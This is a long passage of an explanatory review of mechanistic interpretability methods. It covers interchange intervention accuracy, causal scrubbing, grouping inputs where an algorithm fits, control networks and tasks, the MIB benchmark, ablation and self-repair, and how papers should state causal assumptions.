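Their experiments used synthetic data and five small networks that decide whether a number is divisible by 6. In these networks, one learned factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The match with divisibility by 3 was much weaker, at 0.32 on a measure of dependence that runs from 0 to 1. They note that a weak match is hard to interpret because the network may be using a different strategy.

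In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assume that we already have a correct constructive abstraction in which each variable of the algorithm has its own block of coordinates, and ask how far we can change the coordinates without losing the abstraction. We may apply any invertible function within a block, and we may move coordinates to new positions if we keep track of which block they belong to. Zaghw and colleagues prove that these changes preserve every abstraction built on the blocks, and that any other change breaks at least one.

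The translation between the two XNOR circuits mixes two blocks, because it computes R from both D1 and D2. Setting L alone requires a new rule for D2 instead of a fixed value. The theorem gives a precise reason to treat these circuits as different, whereas two descriptions that differ only within blocks are causally the same.

It doesn't show that the blocks themselves are unique or how to find them. It also assumes an exact abstraction and interventions on whole blocks, but DAS results in language models are usually approximate. Zaghw and colleagues experimented with small autoencoders on synthetic data with a known structure. They transferred edits of whole blocks from one autoencoder to four others with little error, after excluding six that failed to reconstruct the data accurately.

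## Agreement on some inputs and on average

Both algorithms for the XOR network agree with it on all four possible inputs. Nobody can test a language model on every possible text, so its IIA describes only the inputs researchers chose. IIA is also an average, and different patterns of success and failure can have the same average.

### Inputs that always match

A small puzzle that researchers have discussed online shows how much the choice of inputs can matter. A network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. It copies x1 into a hidden unit h1 and x2 into a hidden unit h2, then outputs h1, so the output depends only on x1. We test the network only on (0, 0) and (1, 1).

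Suppose an algorithm copies x2 into a variable V and outputs V, and we match V to h1. With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the swap sets V to 1 in the algorithm and h1 to 1 in the network, and both output 1. The opposite swap gives 0 in both, and swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so IIA is 1. The algorithm also gives the right output when we set V to 0 or 1 by hand. But it uses the wrong input, so on (1, 0) it outputs 0 while the network outputs 1.

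The mistake is about where h1 gets its value, and it shows only on inputs where x1 and x2 differ. The alignment doesn't cause the mistake, because h1 is the unit that determines the output.

One could object that an explanation can state the conditions under which it holds. We could attach "x1 = x2" to the algorithm and make no claim about (1, 0). This is often sensible, because networks can learn rules that work on almost every input they receive but fail on specially constructed ones, and we would still like to explain their typical behaviour.

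The puzzle's author replies that the condition makes the predictions correct but not the explanation. Even on (1, 1), the output is 1 because of x1. This reply seems right if we want to know which steps the network takes. Suppose the connection carrying x2 breaks, so h2 is always 0. The input (1, 1) still satisfies the condition. Someone who believed the algorithm would expect the output to change, but it stays at 1.

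Testing more inputs helps in this case, but no finite set of tests is enough in general, because a second network could match the first on every tested input and differ on the next one. We therefore need some assumption about how networks generalise. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that this problem matters more as search methods become more powerful, because powerful methods can overfit more easily. For example, Sutter and colleagues could not transfer their alignment maps to unseen names. Such failures are a reason to test predictions on new kinds of input.

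### Two meanings of 80%

Even when the inputs are well chosen, some swaps may fail. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an algorithm that succeeds on 70% of swaps is mostly right or could be completely misleading. We can't tell from the score alone, as two imaginary networks, each with an IIA of 80%, show.

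| Base inputs | Share of swaps | Agreement in network A | Agreement in network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Second group | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 80% | 80% |

Network A may use the proposed mechanism everywhere, with a little noise. Network B fits the algorithm perfectly on the first group of inputs and must do something else on the second. If we rely on the algorithm for a new input, we should expect an occasional failure in network A, whereas in network B the chance of failure depends on which group the input belongs to.

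Real results are harder to sort because each swap involves two inputs. Suppose swaps succeed only when both inputs belong to the group that the causal model fits. An IIA of 80% then means the group contains about 89% of the inputs, since 0.89² is about 0.8. But if the inputs form two equal groups, and swaps succeed within each group but never between them, IIA is only 50% even though every input belongs to a group that the model fits. We therefore have to look at which pairs succeed.

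### Groups of interchangeable inputs

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use the results for individual pairs to find out where an algorithm fits. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes don't count against the algorithm.
2. Find an alignment, for example with DAS or whole-state patching.
3. Connect two inputs if the swaps in both directions agree with the algorithm. Then look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs have a connection.
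4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

If every pair of inputs in a group is connected, IIA within the group is 1. But finding the largest such group is computationally hard, and a few failures could break up a group that otherwise fits well. The method therefore accepts groups in which 98% of pairs are connected, and builds each group greedily, starting from the inputs with the most connections.

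In the first experiment, GPT-2 small learned to compute "(o1 and o2) or o3", where each of the three parts depends on whether two symbols in the prompt match. Li and colleagues deliberately started with an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer. Using DAS, they found a subspace in layer 7 where this variable had an IIA of about 0.78.

The inputs fell into two groups. When "o1 and o2" was false, the answer was the same as o3, and when "o1 and o2" was true, the answer was always true. Swaps within each group usually succeeded, but swaps between the groups often failed. This suggests that the subspace holds only o3, which is easy to mistake for the whole answer when "o1 and o2" is false.

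We can check this by calculating the expected IIA. If the subspace holds o3, a swap takes o3 from the source and leaves "o1 and o2" at its base value. The result differs from the source's answer only if the source's o3 is false and the two inputs differ in "o1 and o2". Each of o1, o2 and o3 is true half the time, so if they are independent, this happens in 1/2 × (2 × 1/4 × 3/4) = 3/16 of pairs. The expected IIA is therefore 13/16, or about 0.81, close to the measured 0.78.

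Li and colleagues then gave "o1 and o2" its own variable, which had a near-perfect alignment at a later position. Grouping the inputs around a weaker alignment in layer 5 separated out o1 in the same way. They conclude that the network computes "(o1 and o2) or o3" and not the equivalent "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)". The near-perfect alignment supports the first formula, but the XOR network shows that a good fit for one formula doesn't rule out another.

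The second experiment used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open language model. Each prompt contained ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The algorithm's only variable was the position of the relevant statement. Whole-state patching at the end of the question connected only 24% of pairs. The group that fitted was mostly questions about the first three statements or the last one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found this pattern by inspecting the score at each position.

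New prompts selected by a rule based on those four positions had an IIA of 90%, and those selected by a classifier using sparse autoencoder features had an IIA of 98%. The higher figure is an improvement only if the classifier keeps enough of the inputs, because stricter selection can raise almost any score.

The third result is weaker than it looks. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues tried to isolate the language spoken in a city from its country, continent and time zone. The subspace had an IIA of only 14.3% on new pairs, but about 98% within each of two groups the method found, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language variable between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would also score highly. The same is true of the second group in the logic task, where the answer never varies. A high score within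 a group is informative only if some of the group's swaps should change the output.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method must start from a task and a candidate algorithm, and that most of their algorithms had a single variable. With several interacting variables, errors may accumulate until no large group fits.

### Several algorithms in one account

If one algorithm fits only some inputs, another may fit the rest. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 inputs. In the first four layers, they could align a variable with each number. In layer 11, they could align one only with the complete sum. Between these layers, an algorithm that starts by adding the first two numbers fitted better than those that start with another pair, but it did not fit every input.

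They therefore defined a combined causal model, which uses different intermediate variables for different inputs. For example, it might start by adding the first two numbers when the first number is at most 3, start by adding the last two when the first is between 4 and 6, and compute the whole sum in one step otherwise. They call this last option the trivial model. It fits in every layer but doesn't explain the order of addition.

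This creates a trade-off between coverage and accuracy. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives an IIA of 1, but we learn nothing about intermediate steps. If we instead use one detailed algorithm throughout, the account covers every input but is less accurate. Pîslar and colleagues measure the strength of an account by the share of inputs it assigns to a detailed algorithm.

To build the combination, they choose a minimum IIA and, for each algorithm, find the largest group of inputs on which it reaches that minimum. They keep the algorithm with the largest group, remove those inputs and repeat. Any inputs left over go to the trivial model.

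In layer 7 of the addition network, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than single algorithms when the required IIA was between 0.9 and 1. At 0.8 the difference disappeared. The same pattern appeared in a second GPT-2 small model, which evaluates logical formulas and has 64 possible inputs. In layer 10, at a required IIA of 1, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

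A combination of algorithms can never cover fewer inputs than the best single algorithm, because the procedure starts with that algorithm and adds inputs it doesn't cover. The size of any improvement is more informative than its existence, but it reflects only swaps between inputs in the same group. A group with 75% of the inputs contains about 56% of the possible pairs, and splitting it between two algorithms lowers that share further.

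The division of inputs also needs an explanation. A list of which inputs go with which algorithm may fit the results without letting us predict how the network would handle a new input. The groups in the first logic experiment are more useful because a simple condition, whether "o1 and o2" is true, describes them.

### Testing by resampling

Interchange interventions usually test changes that should affect the output. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead makes every change that should not matter if the explanation is correct.

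Suppose we think that one unit records whether the first of three numbers is above 3, that a second unit does the same for the second number, and that the output depends only on whether at least one of these two numbers is above 3, so the third is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), we can replace the first unit's value with its value on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both inputs. We can replace anything supposedly irrelevant with its value on a random input.

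The method works backwards from the output and makes such replacements at random for every part of the network, so a single run can combine parts of many inputs. If the explanation is right, the average loss should stay about the same. Redwood Research reports the share of performance recovered, where 100% means the original loss and 0% means the loss after shuffling the correct answers.

They tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Two partial explanations recovered 88% and 84%, but the two combined recovered only 72%, because a more detailed explanation allows more replacements. They also studied how a two-layer language model continues repeated text. Their first explanation recovered 35%, and allowing information to flow along extra routes raised this to 86%.

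These tests are demanding because they make many replacements at once. One developer later wrote that the poor scores helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability, and that other researchers had little incentive to use a method that makes their explanations look bad. In a later comment, one of the developers also admitted being confused about how to interpret the percentages.

Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. In the puzzle whose only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), it would accept the algorithm that uses x2, because the only replacement input with the same x2 is the original.

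### Errors that cancel

Adding (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the tests doesn't always help. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) uses the same network, which outputs x1, but gives it the task of computing XOR. The false hypothesis is again that the network outputs x2, so causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random one that has the same x2. This makes x1 random.

| Input | Correct answer | Original error | Average error after resampling |
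|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Resampling lowers the error on two inputs and raises it on the other two. The average error stays at 0.5, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of performance.

This network does no better than guessing, but Scheurer and colleagues also give an example of a network that does. The second network adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is always 1 or −1, and its answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that it ignores the last entry. If we replace that entry with 1 or −1 at random, the error is 0 in a quarter of cases, 4 in another quarter and 2 in the rest. The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for random answers.

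Their other tests were more encouraging. For a network that adds four digits in a fixed order, they tried explanations with all 24 possible orders. Explanations further from the true order generally scored worse, and only those equivalent to it got a perfect score. Cancellation is more likely when the network performs badly, because resampling then has more room to improve some answers.

The simplest remedy is to look at the loss for each input, as Scheurer and colleagues recommend. Readers of their post suggested averaging the size of each change in loss, or looking for the worst permitted replacement. In reply to a related suggestion, a developer of causal scrubbing said that comparing individual outputs can penalise an explanation for leaving out random noise. This is a reasonable defence of averages if we only want to explain average performance, but not if we want to know which input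 the network uses.

IIA avoids this problem because it compares the network's output with the algorithm's after every swap. In the XOR example, the two outputs agree only when the source has x1 = x2, so IIA is 0.5 over all sixteen pairs. But cancellation can affect measures that average the size of an effect, such as a change in log odds.

### Choosing the best score

IIA also depends on which pairs are sampled. Suppose a researcher tests 20 subspaces on 100 random pairs each, and the true IIA of every subspace is 0.70. The best will score about 0.78 on average, purely by chance. Reporting that score makes the chosen subspace look better than it is. Choosing the best of several layers has the same effect. Testing the chosen subspace or layer on fresh pairs removes the bias.

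The best scores for Alpaca have this bias too, but it probably affects the comparison between the four algorithms less than it affects the scores, because each algorithm had the same advantage.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, puts statistical guarantees around such scores. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the score should represent. For n independent pairs from that population, the measured IIA will be within

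√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the true IIA with probability at least 1 − δ. The formula applies if the researcher fixes n in advance and tests one candidate. For several candidates, we can divide δ by their number. If the researcher wants to watch the results and stop at any time, the interval has to hold at every sample size at once, which makes it wider still. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 pairs, the margins are as follows.

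| Test | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| One candidate, fixed sample | ±0.043 |
| Best of 20 candidates, fixed sample | ±0.058 |
| One candidate, stop at any time | ±0.095 |

Asiaee also uses a narrower interval based on betting. A hypothetical gambler bets against each proposed value for the true score. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. The method rejects every value against which the gambler reaches that multiple. It needs far fewer tests when the results vary little.

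In one experiment, Asiaee reduced a hidden layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256 and compared the smaller network with the original under swaps. The best version had an estimated fidelity of 0.99 when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being part of a swap. The betting method needed 64 tests to establish that the true value was above 0.90, while the simpler interval needed 1,141. When the chance was raised to 50%, the same version's fidelity was only 0.69. Both figures can be accurate because they describe different populations of interventions, so a score means little unless the researcher reports how often and how widely the test swaps units.

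The method also lets researchers concentrate their tests on likely failures, giving those tests less weight so that the average still represents the original population. This helps them find counterexamples, but in the digit network it roughly doubled the number of tests needed to establish the 0.90 threshold.

Asiaee distinguishes estimating a score reliably from identifying the right causal structure, and claims to do only the first. In the puzzle with two inputs, we can run all four possible swaps, so the IIA of 1 has no sampling error, but the algorithm still gives x2 as the cause of the output.

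## Tests that tell a faithful mechanism from a good fit

A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers have measured a score, but not how often networks without the proposed mechanism would score as well. Agreement between a network and an algorithm supports the proposed mechanism only to the extent that the agreement would be unlikely without that mechanism.

### What a score of 95% is worth

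Suppose a method scores 95% on a trained network. To judge this score, we run the same method on 20 control networks that we know lack the mechanism. We also assume that the method reaches 95% on nine out of ten networks that do have it. (All of these numbers are invented.)

The control networks might average 94%, with eight of the 20 reaching 95%, or they might average 52%, with none reaching it. A count of zero in a sample of 20 doesn't mean the chance is zero, so we add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count. The estimated chance of reaching 95% without the mechanism is then 9/22, or 0.41, in the first case and 1/22, or 0.05, in the second. Dividing 0.9 by this chance gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the score should multiply our odds that the network has the mechanism.

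| Average score of the controls | Controls that reach 95% | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the mechanism, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 8 of 20 | 2.2 | 69% | 20% |
| 52% | 0 of 20 | 19.8 | 95% | 69% |

Testing more pairs on each network would not change this much. According to the formula Asiaee uses to plan sample sizes, about 74,000 pairs per network would give each score a margin of error of half a percentage point. That is about enough to tell a score of 95% from one of 94%, but many networks without the mechanism would still score about as well as the trained one. More control networks would help, because 20 networks can't show that a result is rarer than about one in 20.

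The choice of control networks matters even more. Networks with random weights are easy to obtain, and high scores on them exposed some of the misleading non-linear maps. But a method that scores 52% on random networks might still score 95% on every network that can do the task, whatever algorithm the network uses. The best controls solve the same task with a different algorithm. Sutter and colleagues had such controls in their experiment with "(a and b) or (b and c)". Rotations distinguished the right algorithm from the wrong one, but the reversible network fitted both almost perfectly, so a perfect score with it was almost no evidence about the trained network's algorithm.

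### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang introduced a similar comparison for probes in 2019. A probe that predicts each word's part of speech from a hidden state may have memorised the answers for particular words. To test this, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained another probe to predict these labels. The network did not learn the random labels in training, so any success on this control task reflects the probe's capacity to memorise. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. If the probes score 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones, selectivity is only 5 points.

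*CausalGym* adapts the idea to interventions. It keeps the two groups of inputs, such as sentences with singular and plural subjects, but replaces the two answers with arbitrary words. If a method can also learn a patch that switches between the arbitrary words, it can create a connection that the model doesn't have. The addition experiment in which switching on the carry had to raise the answer by n instead of 10 was a similar control task.

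A low score on arbitrary words does not show that a map is faithful. Language models often have to predict whether "is" or "are" comes next, so they have directions that switch between these words, but they may have no comparable direction for two unrelated words. A map that joins gender to verb number could therefore score well on the real verbs and badly on the arbitrary words, even though gender has no effect on the verb.

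To catch this error, we should keep the verbs but replace subject number with another input property, such as gender. The model encodes gender in a way that carries over to new words, but a competent model should not use it to choose a verb. If a method makes gender control the verb about as well as subject number does, its success with subject number is only weak evidence of how the model chooses verbs. Random groups of words are too easy a control, because a map that memorises them will fail on new words.

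### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can also measure a method's error rate on networks built to use a particular mechanism. One way to build them is interchange intervention training, whose objective DAS adopted. The researcher assigns some neurons to each variable of an algorithm, then trains the network's weights until swapping those neurons' values between inputs has the predicted effects. Because the neurons are fixed in advance, the agreement cannot come from a flexible search for neurons that fit. But other neurons may carry the same variable. For *InterpBench*, a collection of small transformers with known circuits, Gupta and colleagues (2024) addressed this by also training the parts outside the intended circuit to have no effect.

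For *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues trained a network with a known circuit for the name task, then tested whether circuit-finding methods could recover the right connections between its components. Each method gives every connection an importance score. They measured recovery as the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit has a higher score than a randomly chosen one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

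Nobody knows the complete true circuit of an ordinary language model. One test for these models keeps only the highest-scoring connections and measures how far the model's preference for the right answer departs from its normal value. The score is this distance averaged over circuits of many sizes, and 0 is best.

| Method | Recovery of the known circuit | Distance from GPT-2 small's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
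| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Estimating these effects from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| The same estimate, made in several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 |

How closely a method's circuits match a model's behaviour is a poor substitute for checking whether the method recovers a known circuit. Patching each connection in turn produced the circuits that best reproduced GPT-2 small's behaviour on the name task, but it was worse than random scores at recovering the circuit in the network where the circuit was known. Information flow routes, which compare the vectors that components write and read, recovered the known circuit about as well as the simpler gradient estimate but reproduced GPT-2's behaviour much less well.

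*MIB* gives two possible reasons for the poor result. Patching every connection is slow, so the researchers used fewer examples, and the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when several change together. The comparison also involves only one network with a known circuit. Random scores gave 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little. Success on a network built to have a tidy structure also may not carry over to one that learned its own encoding, and the same limit applies to the networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to keep each variable in its own neurons.

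### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Most of *MIB* tests methods on ordinary language models. In the part on causal variables, participants submit a location in the model and an alignment map for the hidden state there. For most tasks, the benchmark then measures IIA on a private test set, using only inputs the model answers correctly.

The tests include pairs of base and source questions for which different variables predict different outputs. Suppose the base question's options are labelled A to D, and the right answer is D. The source question's options are labelled P to S, and the right answer is Q, the second option. If we replace the base question's value for the answer's position with the source question's value, the output should be B, the second label in the base question. If we replace the value for the answer's letter instead, the output should be Q.

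Another task asks for the country, continent or language of a city. Swapping the language should change the answer to a question about the language but not the answer to one about the continent, and the benchmark balances the two cases. The best scores across the tested layers of Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

| Variable | IIA of whole-state patching | IIA of DAS |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of the answer | 100% | 100% |
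| Position of the answer | 68% | 91% |
| Continent of a city | 62% | 83% |
| Language of a city | 57% | 70% |
| Country of a city | 53% | 64% |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 45% | 65% |

This benchmark already includes the whole-state check that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend. Copying the whole state is enough to transfer the answer's letter, so the perfect DAS score for that variable adds no evidence that DAS isolated it. For the answer's position, DAS scores 23 points higher than copying the whole state, which is better evidence that it separated position from letter. Copying a city's whole state changes all its attributes at once, so it fails on many of the swaps that should have no effect.

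There is no known correct mechanism to check these scores against. *MIB* suggests that the models may have no carry variable or may store it non-linearly, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations. The paper also predicts that beating the baselines on two-digit addition "will require genuine progress". This was too optimistic, since Sutter, Yao and colleagues did far better than the baselines with a map that worked equally well for absurd versions of the carry.

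The same concern applies to a 2025 competition based on the benchmark. Arad and colleagues report that one team made significant gains on the causal-variable tasks by using low-dimensional and non-linear maps. The gains may reflect better descriptions of the models, but extra flexibility can raise IIA even when the description is no better. None of the five baseline methods for these tasks uses a network that lacks the variable. Also running each submission on a few such networks would make the ranking more informative.

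### Predicting errors on new kinds of input

If a network uses a mechanism in general, an account of that mechanism should help us predict what the network does on inputs that weren't used to find it. Geiger, Harding and Icard think prediction and generalisation are the best way to study questions about implementation. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested a practical version of this idea by checking whether causal variables found on familiar prompts could predict which of a model's answers to unfamiliar prompts would be right.

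They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, including the price and name tasks, facts about cities, and multiple-choice questions on many subjects. To make unfamiliar prompts, they changed details that should not matter, such as the currency of the prices or the language of the names. The model made more mistakes on these prompts. For example, its accuracy on the name task fell from 98% to 83% when the names came from another language.

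Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on the new prompt, and record its answer and the contents of the variable's subspace.
2. Patch those contents into several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Use the algorithm to work out what each patched output should be if the variable has the value implied by the model's answer to the new prompt.
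4. Count how many patched outputs match. More matches mean that the answer to the new prompt is more likely to be right.

The idea is that if the model computed the variable in the usual way, its contents should also work in other prompts.

They compared this with the model's confidence, measured by the probability of its answer, and with a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For confidence, the table shows the best of several versions.

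| Change to the prompt | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different currency in the price task | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Different worked examples before questions about cities | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Distracting text in multiple-choice questions | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation was best for eight of the ten changes tested, and it improved on the earlier methods by 13.84% on average. On familiar price prompts, however, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91, so someone choosing between them by those scores would have picked the probe, which failed when the currency changed.

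Some of the advantage may come from the extra model runs and from knowing the algorithm, rather than from the variable itself. A fairer comparison uses the same kind of probe on different features. A probe on the causal variables did better than a probe on background features for seven of the ten changes, and averaged about 0.10 higher across all ten. It did worse on rephrased name prompts, at 0.67 against 0.75. Causal variables therefore seem useful in themselves, though not in every case.

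Variables with a higher IIA generally predicted errors better, but this relationship disappeared near an IIA of 1. Some variables in early layers had a high IIA but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. A variable can therefore be faithful and still fail this test.

A misleading direction can also pass it. In the three-unit network, h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x and the output is 2·h2 + h3. Suppose that on a new kind of input, h3 becomes x + 1 while h1 remains correct. For x = 5, the network outputs 6 instead of 5. We patch from this input into the familiar input x = 1.

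Copying h3, which normally carries the signal, gives an output of 6. This matches the network's own answer, so counterfactual simulation wrongly predicts that the answer is right. Patching along the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives 5, which doesn't match, so the method correctly predicts an error. The misleading direction plays no part in the network's normal computation, but it detects the error better because it happens to pick up an undamaged copy of x. This example is contrived, but it shows that a method can predict errors without correctly describing the mechanism.

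### Removing the supposed variable

A successful swap shows that changing part of a network is sufficient to change the output, but not that the part is necessary for the network's normal behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use this distinction in *Position* to argue for more precise causal claims. Researchers usually test necessity by ablation. They remove the part, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average, and check whether the behaviour breaks down.

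Removing a single direction can make it look essential when it isn't. In the three-unit network with x = 5, the ordinary state is (5, 0, 5). Removing its component along the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the state to (2.5, −2.5, 5) and the output from 5 to 0. The output is 0 for every other x as well, because the removal activates the dormant unit h2. Setting both h1 and h2 to zero leaves the output at 5.

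For this reason, it is better to remove the whole space that the two joined directions span, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues did for the carry. They also removed a random space of the same size, which shows how much damage to expect from any removal. An intervention landscape can also show whether ordinary inputs ever reach the region where the output changes.

Self-repair can produce the opposite error and make an important component look unnecessary. Suppose L is 0 or 1, and a network computes

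c = L, b = max(0, L − c) and output = c + b.

On ordinary inputs b is 0, and c alone carries the answer. If we set c to 0, b becomes equal to L and the output stays right on every input, so ablation suggests that c is unnecessary. Swapping c between inputs also understates its role. If L is 1 in the base and 0 in the source, copying c from the source should change the output to 0, but the backup b keeps it at 1, so IIA over the four possible pairs is 3/4. To see what c does, we have to hold b at 0 while we remove c.

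Language models have backups of this kind. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found attention heads that take over copying names when the main heads are missing. McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that later layers can compensate when researchers remove an attention layer.

Redundant copies cause a similar problem even without repair. If two components each hold a sufficient copy of L, removing only one changes nothing. Mueller argued in 2024 that testing one component at a time misses such causes. Removing components together can reveal them, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A thousand components form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three.

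Joshi and colleagues argue that it is harder to show that a component was necessary for a particular prompt than to show its average effect, because the first claim is about what would have happened on that same prompt without the component. They describe such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a neural network. As Asiaee notes, a network without internal randomness always gives the same result for the same input and intervention, so we can run the prompt with and without the component and compare the answers.

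The harder problem, which Joshi and colleagues also raise, is deciding what to hold fixed. In the self-repair example, removing c would not have changed the output if the backup could respond, but would have changed it if the backup had stayed at 0. Both statements are correct, so anyone who claims that c is necessary should specify whether the backup can respond.

### Stating the assumptions

None of these tests is enough alone, so readers need to know what a causal claim assumes. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that mechanistic interpretability papers state this. A paper should say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, explain how its evidence supports the claim, and list the assumptions the claim needs in a separate section. For each main assumption, it should report a test, estimate how the conclusions would change if the assumption failed, or say what result would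 count against it. It should also discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the main assumptions were false.

Lin and Liu support the proposal with an audit of published papers. One person examined ten papers, including their main text, and found none with a section on assumptions of this kind. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness or alignment accuracy as causal support without separately stating the assumptions, and three did so partly. Two other people then classified 30 papers, and an author rechecked 20 of them.

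The larger audit is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The classifiers saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so finding no assumption sections in 30 papers is almost no evidence about their main text. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 appeared to use a measure in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. They chose the papers deliberately rather than at random and don't present the figures as estimates for the whole field.

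The assumptions also need careful wording. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list the testable assumption that a patch doesn't activate dormant circuits. Their assumption for causal abstraction, that the search finds genuine alignments instead of artefacts, comes close to restating the conclusion. A more useful assumption would be, for example, that the same kind of map scores no higher than 60% on any network that solves the task without computing L. Someone could then disprove the assumption by finding such a network on which the map scores higher. Lin and Liu acknowledge that assumption sections could become a formality and want reviewers to look for substantive tests.

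Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify the quantity they want to know (the estimand), the changes they allow (the intervention class), and all the explanations they cannot tell apart with their evidence (the equivalence class). For the XOR network, the estimand might be the share of all possible swaps that give the predicted output, and the intervention class might be swaps of groups of neurons. The equivalence class then contains both of the algorithms that fit the network perfectly. A researcher who reported this would have no reason to call either one the algorithm that the network uses.

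In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half to say more than the evidence supports. They classified claims partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use without intending a strong causal claim. So the study is better evidence that the language is ambiguous than that half the claims are wrong.

### When prediction and control are enough

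Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Nanda and colleagues to judge interpretability methods by their success on measurable tasks, chosen to bring a larger goal closer. Two results support this approach. Researchers have used directions in a model's hidden state to make the model refuse requests, and concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters play better. Neither result required proof that the researchers had found the model's true variables.

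Joshi and colleagues reply that such successes may not carry over to new situations. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. In their view, success on a chosen task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would succeed on that task but fail at the larger goal.

How much this matters depends on whether we can measure performance where we need it. If a company wants to detect wrong answers to customers' questions, it can check a sample of real answers and count how many errors its detector catches. A detector based on a misleading direction would be acceptable if it kept catching errors, as the one in the three-unit network did. But if someone claims that a model will behave safely in a situation nobody can test beforehand, we can't measure performance there, so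 the claim depends on the model using the same mechanism in that situation. A good fit to the wrong mechanism gives no reason to expect that it will.

How much of the mechanism an explanation must identify also depends on its use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may only require finding the right subspace for a group of related concepts, while editing one piece of knowledge requires finding the individual variables within it. Two explanations that differ only inside the subspace would then work equally well for steering, but editing would require knowing which one is right.
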